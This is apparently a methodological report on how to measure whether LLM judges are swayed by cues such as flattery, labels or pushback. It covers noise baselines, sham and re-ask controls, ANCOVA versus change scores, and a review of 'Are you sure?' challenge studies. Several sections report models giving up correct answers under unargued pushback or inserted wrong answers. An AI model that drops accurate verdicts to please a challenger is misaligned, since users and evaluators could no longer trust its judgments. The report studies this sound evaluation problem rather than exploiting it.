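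Repeated splitting can pick a different winner each time, so the result describes the search procedure rather than one particular phrase. The result also depends on how the candidates are chosen. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single winner with a weighted average of the candidates. In its main experiments, a prompt with 80% accuracy gets only about 1.1 times the weight of one with 70% (calculated here from the paper's formula). The estimate is therefore close to the average of all the shortlisted prompts and could understate the best one's accuracy.

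Fresh data can serve this purpose only once. If a phrase fails on the fresh data and the researcher tries the other 99 on it until one passes, that data has become part of the search. With a 5% false-positive rate and independent tests, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 useless phrases would pass.

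## Which control conditions separate noise from manipulation?

Testing a cue on fresh answers shows whether a change in scores recurs, but not what causes it. A judge that changes its verdict after a flattering sentence is added might have changed it anyway, or because it was asked twice, or because the prompt got longer. A control condition keeps one of these other possible causes and leaves out the manipulation, so researchers can measure that cause's effect and subtract it.

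| Control | What it removes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged repeat | Run-to-run noise | Effects of a second question or of added text |
| Repeats of every condition | Errors that arise when some conditions are noisier than others | Effects of a second question or of added text |
| Re-ask control: a request to reconsider, with no argument or cue | Effect of a second question | Effect of the extra text |
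| Length-matched neutral text | Effect of a longer prompt | Effect of the cue's form, such as a label or a confident statement |
| Sham cue: the cue's form without its relevant content | Effect of the cue's form | Any effect of the sham itself |
| Counterbalanced direction | Noise that looks like movement toward the named answer | Real effects in opposite directions, which cancel |
| Matched substitute item | Effects of an item's difficulty or quality | Differences that the matching missed |
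| Random assignment to an untreated group | Regression to the mean, memory of the first answer, outside events | Scale limits and unequal dropout |

### Unchanged repeats

The simplest control is to run the same evaluation again. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, used this control when testing judges that decide whether an AI agent has followed a safety policy. They reworded the policy without changing its meaning and counted how many verdicts changed. Each judge had also assessed every case three times with the original wording, at temperature 0.

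Rewording changed 7% to 9% of GPT-5.4 mini's verdicts, but 6.8% also differed between two runs with unchanged wording. The pooled excess over this baseline was 1.1 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Only 0.7% of Claude Haiku 4.5's verdicts differed between unchanged runs, and its excess of 3.6 points was significant. Raw change rates alone would have made GPT-5.4 mini seem more sensitive to wording than Haiku.

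The repeats used to measure noise have to come from the judge being tested. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Names Change Verdicts*, tested whether irrelevant details, such as a name or the prestige of a source, change 11 models' decisions about hiring, lending and other matters. They used 300 pairs of nearly identical texts to estimate the noise at about 5%, and applied that figure to every model. Swapping names changed 2.2% of decisions on average, so they treated the effect of names as no larger than noise. But three of the models changed only 1.1% to 1.3% of their decisions across all the swaps, so their noise must have been well below 5%. A shared baseline could hide a small real effect in models this steady.

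### The Arena-Hard rerun study

A manipulation can also make a judge more or less consistent, so repeating only the original condition isn't always enough. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) repeated every condition, using 500 difficult coding and mathematics prompts from Arena-Hard, each with one fixed answer from GPT-4.1 mini and one from o3-mini. The judge was a fixed version of GPT-4.1 at temperature 0.

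Yorke tested eight set-ups, which combined three choices. The judge used either Arena-Hard's usual criteria or criteria that put accuracy first. It either reasoned before its verdict or gave only a label. Its prompt either described the task as coding assistance or didn't. The default set-up ran three times and the others twice, making 17 runs in one day. In every run, the judge saw each pair of answers in both orders. Yorke averaged the two verdicts and recorded either a win for the model that came out ahead or a tie.

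When the default set-up ran again unchanged, 21.2% of prompts changed outcome (95% confidence interval 18.4% to 24.1%). The average score barely moved (52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 out of 100 in the three runs) because most of the changes cancelled out. Of the 105 prompts that changed between the first two runs, 56 moved toward GPT-4.1 mini and 49 toward o3-mini. Most moved into or out of a tie, and only 2.0% of prompts went from a win for one model to a win for the other.

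A test-retest disagreement rate of 21.2% is more than twice the highest rate Ayyagari found for pairwise verdicts at temperature 0. Yorke's two models were closely matched and each outcome depended on two verdicts, which could raise the rate, but counting the narrowest wins as ties lowers it only to 19.3%. The output format may matter more, because disagreement was 17.7% to 21.2% in the set-ups with reasoning and 2.0% to 7.0% in those with only a label.

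The table compares three set-ups, each with a single change, with the default.

| Change to the default | Change in average score | Outcomes that differ from the default | Set-up's own test-retest disagreement | Excess change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding description added | +0.47 | 23.3% | 17.7% | 3.8 points |
| Accuracy first | −0.49 | 26.9% | 19.3% | 6.7 points |
| Label only | −4.09 | 41.6% | 5.6% | 28.2 points |

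Most of the raw changes in the first two rows are noise. The coding description's effect came mainly from the mathematics prompts, for which the description was false. The excess was 5.5 points on those prompts and 2.2 on the coding prompts, where the interval included zero.

The label-only set-up mainly increased ties, from 18.5% of outcomes to 43.5%. Only 4.0% of prompts switched winner. The set-up also dropped the instructions to write a reference answer and correct mistakes, so the missing reasoning may not be the only cause of these changes.

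These were changes to a judge's instructions, and a judge told to put accuracy first is supposed to decide some cases differently. But the same comparison would work for a flattering sentence. It would also detect effects that the average score hides, since putting accuracy first changed the average by only half a point. Of the 496 prompts with complete results, 131 kept the same outcome in all 17 runs.

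At least one of the unstable verdicts involved a clear difference in quality. On one programming prompt, GPT-4.1 mini's program failed all three worked examples and o3-mini's passed them all. In a May run, the default judge recorded a decisive win for the program that failed. A rerun in August reversed the verdict.

### Why the calculation subtracts the noise of both conditions

Write F(x, y) for the share of outcomes that differ between a run of condition x and a run of condition y, averaged over all such pairs of runs. Yorke's estimator is:

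excess change = F(new, default) − ½ [F(new, new) + F(default, default)]

For the label-only set-up, this gives 41.6 − ½ (5.6 + 21.2) = 28.2 points.

An example shows why both terms are necessary. Suppose the judge chooses A half the time without a cue and always chooses A with it. A run with the cue and a run without it disagree 50% of the time. Two runs without the cue also disagree 50% of the time, so subtracting only that rate gives an effect of zero. Two runs with the cue never disagree, so subtracting only that rate gives an effect of 50 percentage points. Subtracting the average of the two rates gives an effect of 25 percentage points.

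More generally, let p be the chance of verdict A without the cue and q the chance with it. For a single item, the expected excess is:

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) − ½ [2p(1 − p) + 2q(1 − q)] = (p − q)²

The expected excess is therefore zero only if the cue leaves every item's chances unchanged. Subtracting only the default condition's noise instead gives (q − p)(1 − 2p), which is zero for any evenly split item (p = 1/2) and negative for some real effects. Both formulas were derived for this report.

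The choice of which disagreement to subtract matters most for the label-only set-up, whose noise differs most from the default's. Its excess is 20.5 points if Yorke subtracts only the default's disagreement and 36.0 points if Yorke subtracts only the label-only set-up's own. For accuracy first, subtracting only the default's disagreement gives 5.7 points, close to the original 6.7. For the coding description, it gives 2.1 points, with an interval from −0.2 to 4.5 that includes zero, so the evidence for that effect depends on the estimator.

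The estimator has drawbacks in a manipulation study. A cue that only makes the judge more consistent still produces an excess, which Yorke counts as part of the effect. Squaring also makes moderate effects look small. On a close comparison, a cue that raises the chance of the named answer from 50% to 75% produces an excess of only about 6 points. The runs must also be independent, because stored replies to repeated prompts would make the excess too large.

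### Asking again and adding text

Asking a judge to reconsider can change its verdict even without an argument. Dutta and Moharir found almost no such effect. Their judges changed 2 of 200 verdicts on an unchanged repeat and none of 200 after a neutral request to reconsider. But in Huang and Zhang's conversations without pushback, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed as many as 26% of its answers to long arithmetic problems.

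*Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (Hu and Qu, 2026) compared several controls in one experiment. Six small open models answered multiple-choice questions, read some inserted text, and answered again without random sampling. A simple request to double-check turned 10.3% of correct answers into wrong ones. Six lines of general reminders, such as one to review the question carefully, raised the rate to 19.7%. With text asserting a nonexistent option, the rate was 15.2%. When the text repeated a wrong answer that was among the options, without attributing it to any speaker, the rate was 66.5%.

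The estimated effect of the wrong answer is 56, 47 or 51 percentage points, depending on which control is subtracted (calculated here). An unchanged rerun would probably have shown almost no changes, because the models' answers were generated without random sampling. Nearly the whole 66.5% would then have looked like an effect of the wrong answer. The reminders may have done more than lengthen the prompt, since six requests to check an answer can suggest that it is wrong.

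A sham cue also copies the manipulation's form. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, judges compared two answers from the same model, with irrelevant labels attached. With a standard prompt, the labels moved 18% to 49% of four judges' verdicts toward one side. A study that compared meaningful labels with no labels could mistake this general effect of labelling for an effect of the labels' meaning. Similarly, when Weng and colleagues added version numbers and review notes to a safety policy, 2.5% to 10.5% of verdicts changed, mostly from safe to unsafe, which noise alone wouldn't explain.

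Sham text can also test apparent protection against manipulation. In Huang and Zhang's experiments, models gave in to pushback slightly less often when their earlier answer included reasons. Filler of the same length, which claimed careful thought but gave no reasons, provided much of that protection.

A sham can have effects of its own. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) gave a judge the source document for a different item, matched for task and length. The judge flagged more text as wrong, and some of the extra flags marked real errors by chance. AI agents answering questions did worse with another item's information (20% accuracy) than with none (32% and 45% for the two agents). A real source would look more helpful compared with this sham than compared with no source, so a study should include both controls.

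Using many shams reduces dependence on any one of them. Basu and Chakraborty made 20 versions of each text with random word substitutions, matched in length to the real swap. Their test statistic is the share of texts on which the real swap changes the decision more often than the random ones do, and it has to exceed 55%. But a text can count only if the real swap changed its decision, so the statistic can't exceed the real swap's rate of change, which was around 5% (derived here). Subtracting the average rate of change under the random swaps from the rate under the real swap would avoid this problem.

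### Counterbalancing the direction

When a coin toss decides which answer t the cue names, random reversals no longer look like persuasion, and the researcher can calculate:

directional steering = P(judge chooses t after the cue) − P(judge chooses t after a neutral request)

In Dutta and Moharir's counterbalanced test, judges chose the named answer 49.4% of the time after a challenge and 51.3% after a neutral request. The challenges changed 19.4% of verdicts but didn't steer the judges toward the named answers.

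To test labels, *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) has the judge compare each pair of answers twice, swapping the labels the second time but keeping the wording and punctuation the same. A judge that prefers the first answer will prefer it both times, so that preference cancels out. Real effects in opposite directions also cancel out, but the excess change can reveal them.

### Matched items, random assignment and positive controls

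Researchers can't add or remove some cues without changing the item. To test whether judges favor their own work, *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) compares a judge's preference for its own wrong answer with its preference for a similarly wrong answer from another model.

An AI judge that keeps no memory between calls can assess every item with and without the cue, but a person remembers the first question. Persuasion studies therefore need to randomly assign participants to a treated or untreated group and measure both groups twice, as Schnuerch and colleagues did in their conformity experiment. Scale limits and uneven dropout between the groups can still distort the comparison.

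In studies of AI judges, random assignment mainly protects against changes in the service during the experiment. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned instructions and answer orders before making any calls, and balanced them across twelve time blocks. If the provider changed the service partway through, the effect would not be concentrated in one condition.

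Another control tested whether judges would name a winner between two identical answers. Two Qwen judges never did so in 102 pairs, with either neutral or strict instructions. But a judge that called everything a tie would also pass this test. When one answer was known to be better, one of the judges picked it 82.4% of the time with neutral instructions and 58.8% with strict ones.

Manipulation studies need a positive control, meaning a change that should alter verdicts, because a judge that doesn't respond to its instructions won't respond to flattery either. Weng and colleagues replaced a strict safety policy with a lenient one, which changed between 32% and 71% of verdicts, almost all from unsafe to safe.

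### Why the run that sorts the items can't also be the baseline

A researcher runs the judge twice on the constructed set of 600 settled comparisons and 400 near-ties, and keeps the 800 on which both verdicts agree, to test only stable comparisons. Noise in this group appears to be zero. The researcher then adds a cue that does nothing, and 100 of the 800 verdicts change, because 200 of them were near-ties that had agreed by luck and half of those change on another run. The cue seems to have an effect of 12.5 points. The correct baseline is a third run without the cue, which would also have changed 100 verdicts.

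Yorke used the default set-up's third run to sort prompts by how clearly one answer had won, then measured the noise in each group by counting changes between the other two runs. With the set-up unchanged, results differed between those two runs for 43.4% of the prompts that had tied exactly in the third run, but for only about 5% of those with the clearest winners. If Yorke had used the first run both to sort prompts and to measure changes, a prompt that usually produced a narrow win but happened to tie in that run would have been placed in the tied group, then counted as a change when the second run returned it to a win. Huang and Zhang likewise used a separate set of answers to decide which stories were close calls for each model.

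Weng and colleagues used the same three runs to measure noise and to set the reference verdict, which was the majority of the three. A new run agrees with the majority more often than with a single run. If a judge gives its usual verdict 90% of the time, two single runs disagree 18% of the time, but a new run disagrees with the majority of three only 12% of the time. A rewording with no effect would therefore have an excess of −6 points on such items. By this report's calculation, the bias can reach half of the measured noise, so GPT-5.4 mini's excess of 1.1 points could be as much as 3.4 points too low.

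### A protocol for a new experiment

This protocol combines the controls for a study of whether a cue changes a judge's choice between two answers.

1. Decide on the cue, the main outcome and the smallest effect that would matter. Choose the items without looking at the judge's scores, and leave out any that were part of a search for the cue.
2. Run the unchanged evaluation twice on about 100 items to estimate the noise, then calculate how many items the study needs.
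3. Write three versions of each prompt: one unchanged, one with a sham cue and one with the real cue. If the cue comes in a follow-up message, end all three conversations with the same request for a verdict, so that the unchanged version serves as a re-ask control.
4. Toss a coin for each item to decide which answer the cue will favor. Randomize the order of the two answers across items, and keep it the same in all versions of an item.
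5. Run the real and sham versions twice each and the unchanged version three times. Shuffle all the calls together, use one fixed version of the judge, and turn off stored replies.
6. Include some pairs of identical answers and some pairs in which one answer is known to be better.
7. Subtract the sham result from the real one to find the net movement toward the named answer. Then calculate the excess change, using the noise of both conditions. To get confidence intervals, resample whole items, since runs of the same item are related.
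8. Use only the third unchanged run to sort items into close and clear cases, and leave that run out of the noise estimate for each group.
9. Report the noise in every condition along with both outcomes.

Each condition needs at least two runs to estimate its noise, and the unchanged condition needs a third for sorting. More runs add little when results are averaged over many items. When Weng and colleagues used six unchanged runs instead of three, their noise estimates moved by at most 0.4 points and the pooled excess by at most 0.8.

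Beyond that minimum, extra calls usually help more on new items than on repeats. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) shows that new items reduce the uncertainty due to differences between items, which repeats cannot do. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) tested the trade-off on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark with no judge. Using the budget for three repeats of each question produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as a planned mix of questions, prompts and repeats.

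Suppose the pilot shows that two runs disagree on 20% of items, and the smallest effect that matters is a net movement of 5 points toward the named answer. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% significance level, the number of items is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / 0.05²

V is the variance, across items, of the difference between the real and sham results. With one run of each version, V is about equal to the disagreement rate, 0.20, and n is 627 items. Averaging two runs of each version halves V to 0.10 and reduces n to 314. If the cue affects some items more than others, V falls by less than half and the study needs more than 314 items. The one-run and two-run designs both take about 1,255 calls, but only the two-run design can also estimate the excess change. Adding three unchanged runs per item to the two-run design brings the total to about 2,200 calls.

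If the excess change is the main outcome, Weng and colleagues' formula gives a sample size of 185 items to detect an excess of 5 points when the noise is 5%, and 477 to detect 3 points. With 20% noise, it gives 527 items for 5 points (calculated here). That is probably more than necessary, because the formula ignores the benefit of averaging several runs. The confidence interval for Yorke's accuracy-first result implies that about 225 prompts would be enough, with three runs of one set-up and two of the other. The uncertainty in the pilot's estimate is a reason to choose a larger number, since a pilot of 100 items could easily show a disagreement rate between 12% and 28% when the true rate is 20%.

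## Which statistical corrections work, and which add error?

Many published studies have no control condition. Researchers can't add one after collecting the data, so they can only choose how to analyze it. Four analyses are common, and they can give four different answers from the same scores.

### Four analyses of one data set

The constructed set from earlier has 1,000 answers, with an average score of 6, a standard deviation of 1.7 and a reliability of 0.6. A researcher scores them all, adds flattery to some, and scores them all again. Flattery raises the score of each answer it is added to by exactly 0.5 points.

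The raw change is the flattered answers' second average minus their first. The difference in change subtracts the change in the unflattered answers. A comparison of second scores alone ignores the first run. Analysis of covariance (ANCOVA) compares the second scores of answers that had the same first score, by fitting this equation:

second score = a + b × flattered + c × first score

"Flattered" is 1 or 0, and b, the estimated effect, equals the gap between the two groups' average second scores minus c times the gap between their average first scores. In the constructed set, c equals the reliability, 0.6.

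The table shows the result we calculated each analysis would give on average. In the last row, the answers come from two AI models, and the flattered model's answers already had a lasting average 1 point higher than the other model's. Each model's answers have a standard deviation of 1.7 and a reliability of 0.6.

| Answers that got flattery | Raw change | Difference in change | ANCOVA | Second scores alone |
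|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random 500 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A random half of the lowest 100 (others left out) | 1.69 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The 500 with the lowest first scores | 1.04 | 1.59 | 0.50 | −1.13 |
| All those from the better model | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 1.50 |

The raw change is correct only if nobody picked the answers by their first scores and nothing else changed between the runs. The other three analyses are correct when assignment was random, even within a group of low-scoring answers.

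In the third row, the first score alone determined which answers got flattery. ANCOVA holds that score constant, so it finds the true effect. The difference in change is wrong because regression to the mean raises the flattered answers' scores by 0.54 points and lowers the others by 0.54. No first score occurs in both groups, so ANCOVA relies heavily here on its assumption that first and second scores have a straight-line relationship. *Lord's 'paradox' explained* (Tennant, Tomova and colleagues, 2023) advises restricting such comparisons to the range where the groups overlap.

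In the last row, only ANCOVA fails. Among answers that first scored 6, those from the better model were probably unlucky and those from the weaker model were probably lucky. Without flattery, their expected second scores are 6.2 and 5.8. ANCOVA adds that gap of 0.4 to its estimate of flattery's effect.

### Precision when assignment was random

With random assignment, comparing second scores alone, subtracting the first score, and using ANCOVA differ in precision. If r is the correlation between first and second scores, subtracting the first score leaves 2(1 − r) of the variance in second scores, or 80% at r = 0.6. ANCOVA leaves 1 − r², or 64%, so about 640 answers analyzed with ANCOVA give the same precision as 1,000 analyzed using second scores alone. If r is below 0.5, subtracting the first score gives a noisier estimate than ignoring it.

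*Statistical analysis of two arm randomized pre-post designs with one post-treatment measurement* compared six unbiased methods and found that ANCOVA and one repeated-measures model tied for most precise. *Does Exercise Improve Cognitive Performance?* describes a consensus among methodologists in favor of ANCOVA for randomized experiments.

ANCOVA also corrects for chance differences between the groups' first scores. If the flattered answers happen to average 0.3 points higher on the first scoring, comparing only the second scores will overstate the effect by 0.18 points on average, and comparing the changes in score will understate it by 0.12. ANCOVA avoids both biases. Egbewale, Lewis and Sim (2014), in *Bias, precision and statistical power of analysis of covariance*, reached the same conclusion from 126,000 simulated trials.

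Noise lowers c, but correcting it from 0.6 to 1 is a mistake in a randomized study, because the correction turns ANCOVA into the difference in change and brings back the error of 0.12.

### Lord's paradox

The last row of the table is an instance of Lord's paradox, which the psychometrician Frederic Lord described in 1967. In his example, a university weighs its students in September and again in June. Neither the men's average weight nor the women's changes. One statistician compares the changes and concludes that sex made no difference. Another uses ANCOVA and finds that men gained more than women with the same September weight.

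Whether change scores or ANCOVA give the right answer depends on how the weights would have changed without the effect being studied, which can't be determined from the weights. Tennant and colleagues simulated data in which sex continued to affect weight during the year, by 6.0 kg among people with the same September weight. The difference in change between the sexes was 0.0 kg, because the September gap would have narrowed by 6.0 kg without this effect. ANCOVA gave 6.0 kg when the September weights were free of noise. For this reason, Tennant and colleagues recommend against change scores in most observational research.

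Their exception applies when the gap between the groups would have stayed constant without the manipulation. A judge scoring the same texts twice comes unusually close to meeting this condition, because a fixed judge's lasting score for an unchanged text should not drift. The difference in change is therefore the better analysis in the last row, unless a low first score was the reason for adding the cue, a new version of the judge is harsher on one group, or one group is near the top of the scale. A constant gap is much harder to defend for people, whose opinions may already be drifting.

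According to Tennant and colleagues, the two analyses usually err in opposite directions, so a non-randomized study should report both. *Incorporating Baseline Outcome Data in Individual Participant Data Meta-Analysis of Non-randomized Studies* warns against adjusting for a baseline measured after the exposure, because doing so can remove part of the effect.

### Noise in the first score

ANCOVA's error in the last row is (1 − r) times the lasting gap between the groups. The first score is a noisy stand-in for lasting quality, so adjusting for it removes only 60% of the gap. Averaging several first scores helps, because the average of k runs has a higher reliability:

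rₖ = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The true effect of flattery is 0.50. ANCOVA estimates it as 0.90 with one run, 0.75 with two, 0.64 with four and 0.56 with ten. Tennant and colleagues also found that extra measurements reduced the error but did not remove it. With noisy weights, ANCOVA estimated the 6.0 kg effect as 7.8 kg, and averaging two September measurements reduced the estimate to 7.0 kg.

Running a judge ten times and averaging the scores takes little compute, but the runs must vary whatever varied between the original scorings. If researchers used the first run's scores to choose which answers got the cue, the average must also include that run.

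More elaborate models, such as latent change score models, which try to separate lasting values from noise, don't avoid the problem. *Dangers of including outcome at baseline as a covariate* simulated these models and showed that regressing change on the starting value could still produce an apparent effect on change where no true change had occurred. Measuring the outcome with several indicators did not reliably prevent this.

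### Does the effect depend on the starting score?

Some studies ask whether a manipulation affects low-scoring answers more than high-scoring ones. As shown earlier, noise alone makes low scores rise and high scores fall. If a researcher plots change against first score, an inert cue gives a line with a slope of r − 1. That is −0.4 in the constructed set, and it would be −0.42 and −0.23 for the two judges in *The Coin Flip Judge?*

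Now suppose the cue's real effect changes by β for each extra point of lasting score. A formula in Fontanari and Santos (2025), *When correcting for regression to the mean is worse than no correction*, can be rearranged to give:

observed slope = r(1 + β) − 1

Researchers have proposed several ways to estimate β or test whether it is zero. Oldham's 1962 method correlates the change with the average of the two scores instead of with the first score. Goldsmith and colleagues defend it as a guard against regression to the mean, and note that the correlation is zero exactly when both sets of scores have the same variance. In 2005, Kelly and Price popularized adding 1 − ρ to the observed slope, where ρ is the correlation between first and second scores. Blomqvist's 1977 method solves the equation above for β, so it needs a value for r.

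The table applies all three to the constructed set (calculated here).

| Cue | True β | Observed slope | Blomqvist | Kelly and Price | Oldham's correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inert | 0 | −0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Raises a random half by 1 point, lowers the rest by 1 | 0 | −0.40 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| Moves lasting scores 40% of the way to 6 | −0.40 | −0.64 | −0.40 | −0.10 | −0.27 |
| Does both | −0.40 | −0.64 | −0.40 | −0.01 | −0.02 |

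In the last row, the methods of Oldham and of Kelly and Price almost completely miss a large real effect. Both infer the noise from the spread of the scores or the correlation between them, instead of using a measurement of it, and a cue that affects some answers more than others changes both the spread and the correlation.

Fontanari and Santos argue that correcting can be worse than doing nothing, mainly because the Kelly–Price correction always moves the slope upward, whether or not there is any noise to correct. If β is below −1, meaning that the cue reverses the order of the answers, the correction moves the estimate away from the true value. In simulations with a true β of −0.5 and fewer than 50 subjects, the uncorrected slope had a smaller typical error than either the Kelly–Price or the Blomqvist estimate. But when β was zero, Kelly–Price did best in samples below 200.

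Blomqvist's method is unbiased if the researcher knows the size of the noise, but with 100 subjects its variance was about twice that of the uncorrected slope. With fewer than 50 subjects it sometimes gave extreme estimates, because it divides by an estimate of the lasting variance between subjects, and that estimate can be close to zero.

Fontanari and Santos recommend leaving the slope uncorrected and comparing it with r − 1 instead of zero. Noise alone would produce a slope of r − 1 if the reliability is r. The researcher resamples the subjects thousands of times to get a confidence interval for the slope and checks whether it contains r − 1. Fontanari and Santos tried this on 30 lizards whose heat tolerance was measured before and after a heat treatment. The slope was −0.87, with an interval from −1.26 to −0.42, so noise alone could explain it if the reliability was 0.585 or lower. In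 data on 111 birds, the slope of change in the length of telomeres, the caps on chromosomes, was −0.77 uncorrected, −0.52 with Blomqvist's method and 0.01 with Kelly–Price. Using a published reliability of 0.479, they calculated that noise alone would give −0.521, just inside the uncorrected slope's interval of −1.037 to −0.517.

The advice is sound, but the case against Blomqvist's correction is weaker for AI judges than for lizards. His formula divides by r, the reliability of the scores, which scales the estimate and its uncertainty by the same factor. With r fixed, testing his slope against zero is the same as testing the uncorrected slope against r − 1 (derived here). A judge can also score thousands of answers, and researchers can measure its reliability directly. They can then use the uncorrected slope to test for an effect and Blomqvist's to estimate its size.

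A wrong value of r is the larger danger. For the inert cue, assuming r = 0.8 gives a Blomqvist slope of −0.25, and assuming 0.5 gives +0.20. Chiolero and colleagues describe an alternative that needs only one more run, in which the researcher regresses the change on a separate repeat of the first score. The noise in that repeat does not affect the change, so an inert cue gives a slope of zero. A real slope has the right sign but is too small. For the compressing cue, it is −0.24 instead of −0.40.

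### Verdicts, ordered scores and repeated items

All these methods treat scores as quantities on an even scale. For ordered scores, Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, recommend an ordered logistic model. It assumes that the judge's impression lies on a continuous scale, which cutpoints divide into the recorded scores. If φ is the position of an answer on that scale and cⱼ is the cutpoint above score j, then:

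log-odds of a score of j or lower = cⱼ − φ

The cue shifts φ. A shift of 1 raises the share of top scores from 20% to 40% in one group of answers and from 80% to 92% in another, so the model treats these changes as equal even though they differ in percentage points. A similar model with a single cutpoint handles yes/no verdicts. Researchers can also include the judge and the item in the model, and check whether adding the cue improves its predictions. Dubois and colleagues demonstrate all this on simulated data, which can't show how well the method's assumptions fit real judges.

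No such model corrects for selection, so a study that flattered only low scorers still needs a control arm.

When a study has a control arm, the test should pair the results by item. Suppose 20% of 1,000 verdicts change after a cue and 15% after a sham cue. If 80 items change in both arms, then 120 change only after the cue and 70 only after the sham. The difference between the arms comes entirely from those 190 items. The paired 95% confidence interval for the 5-point excess runs from 2.3 to 7.7 points, compared with 1.7 to 8.3 if the researcher treats the arms as separate samples. For scores, a sign-flip test also pairs the results by item. It randomly swaps the two labels within each item many times and counts how often the shuffled difference is as large as the observed one. Sunkavalli used this test for the shifts between judge versions.

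Scoring the same answers again reduces only the scoring noise, as *CyclicJudge* (2026) shows, so repeated runs of one item do not count as separate items. Suppose a researcher scores 100 answers 20 times with a cue and 20 times without it, and the cue's true effect varies between answers with a standard deviation of 1 point. With the noise of the constructed set, the standard error of the average effect is 0.11. Treating the 2,000 pairs of scores as independent would understate it as 0.04 (calculated here). Ayyagari traced most of the uncertainty in leaderboard positions to the limited number of prompts. Resampling whole items, as in the protocol for new experiments, gives the right interval.

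### Simulating a study in which nothing happened

Formulas become unreliable when noise, scale limits and selection act together. A researcher can instead simulate the whole study with no effect and see how often the published result appears. *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance* (Topaz and Bahl, 2026) applies this method to a dispute at Brown University. An economics class averaged 95.7 out of 100 on a take-home midterm and 48.8 on a supervised final. The professor blamed AI use for the gap, while others blamed anxiety, a harder final, students dropping out and regression to the mean.

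The simulations used the classical score model, with scores cut off at 0 and 100. The standard deviations were initially set at 12 points for ability and 7 for noise, which implies a reliability of 0.75, and later runs varied both. To imitate the selection, the simulations started each class with 86 students and removed either the 27 most able or the 27 with the highest midterm scores, leaving 59, the number who finished the real course.

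Next, they tested the innocent explanations under the most favorable assumptions. They set the average ability and the drop between exams so that simulated classes matched both real averages, however large a drop that required. The two remaining features to test were the correlation between the real midterm and final scores, which was only 0.06, and the standard deviation of the students' changes, which was 22.8 points.

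They then generated 2,000 classes for each combination of settings and counted a class as a match if it was at least as extreme on both features. No class matched at any setting with a reliability above 0.47. Matches became common only when the exams were mostly noise. At a reliability of 0.26, 188 to 315 of the 2,000 classes matched, depending on which students left.

Regression to the mean and the ceiling therefore don't explain these scores, unless the exams barely measured anything. The simulation reproduced the averages but gave too many perfect midterms (52% at the baseline settings, against 39% in the real class).

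Topaz and Bahl also checked what their method could miss. A permutation test, which shuffled the final exam scores among the students, detected no link between the midterm and the final. They estimated that this test would detect a true correlation of 0.5 in 93% of classes, but a correlation of 0.2 in only 23%. When they simulated honest classes in which the two exams tested unrelated skills, 41% of those classes matched the real pattern. The scores show that midterm results hardly carried over to the final, but they don't establish that students cheated.

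The same steps work for a study of an AI judge. The researcher simulates lasting scores and noise, rounds the results to whole numbers, limits them to the ends of the scale, applies the study's rule for choosing items, and calculates the study's statistic. Repeating this a few thousand times with no simulated effect gives the range of results that noise can produce. A researcher with access to the judge can measure its reliability rather than assume a value, as Topaz and Bahl had to.

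Shuffling real data can replace simulation when the question is simple. Sunkavalli tested whether adjusting for judges' harshness would reverse which of two judges agreed more with human scores. The largest reversal among 66 pairs was 0.029, but shuffled data could produce reversals of up to 0.107. This 0.107 threshold was based on the largest reversal in each shuffle, so it also accounted for the search across 66 pairs.

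### What a study without a control arm can still show

| Data in hand | What the researcher can do | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The same version of the judge still runs | Rerun the original and altered items together, with a sham cue | Little, if the new runs replace the old ones |
| Two scores for every item, with no selection | Use the average change, which needs no correction for regression | Effects of added text, of asking twice or of a changed judge |
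| Items picked by first score, with a reliability measured on the same pool | Subtract the expected regression, (1 − r)(m − first average) | The same effects, plus scale limits |
| Items picked by first score, with an unknown reliability | Calculate the reliability at which noise explains everything | Whether the judge was steadier than that |
| Changed verdicts between two options, with no reruns | Treat a rate clearly above 50% on unselected items as more than independent noise | Any lower rate |
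| Two averages for a selected group and nothing about the rest | Nothing | Whether there was any effect |

The break-even reliability in the fourth row is 1 − change / (m − first average). The lowest 100 flattered answers rose by 1.69 points from an average of 3.02, while the full set averaged 6. Noise could therefore explain the whole rise only if r was 0.43 or lower. If other evidence shows that the judge's reliability on similar answers is 0.6 or more, part of the rise is a real effect of the flattery or has another cause.

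The 50% limit in the fifth row follows from the earlier formula for disagreement, 2p(1 − p), which never exceeds one half. The limit doesn't apply to items selected because of their first verdict, since an unusual verdict can have more than a 50% chance of changing.

Researchers can't retest survey participants under the original conditions once they have read the argument, and they can't rerun a judge model that its provider has withdrawn. In those studies, a correction can at best remove the change expected from regression to the mean, but not changes that may have other causes.

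## Do judges really give way when their verdicts are challenged?

Judges reverse their verdicts far more often when challenged than when rerun. It is less clear that they follow the challenger's argument, because in most experiments the challenger opposes whatever the judge said first. The common claim that pressure turns good verdicts into bad ones also needs a baseline, which the studies behind it rarely include.

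Most of the evidence comes from three 2026 studies, each making several claims. Below, a claim survives if it holds after correction for noise and selection, shrinks if the effect is smaller after correction, fails if the effect disappears, and is undetermined if the published data can't settle it.

### The "Are you sure?" experiments

In an earlier study with the same basic design, *Are You Sure?*, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) had ten language models answer classification questions, then questioned each answer with a short remark. The models changed 46% of their answers on average, and their accuracy fell by 17 points.

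No condition asked the models to reconsider neutrally, so the 46% may include changes caused by noise or by being asked twice, as well as by disagreement. Comparing the remarks with each other removes most of that problem. The models changed 27.3% of their answers after "Are you sure?" and 57.3% after "I don't think so, are you sure?" Both remarks ask the same question about the same answers, so the 30-point difference (calculated here) comes from the stated disagreement. The share of the 46% that counts as giving way is still unknown. The models are also long out of date, and GPT-4, the most accurate of them, changed only 12.8% of its answers.

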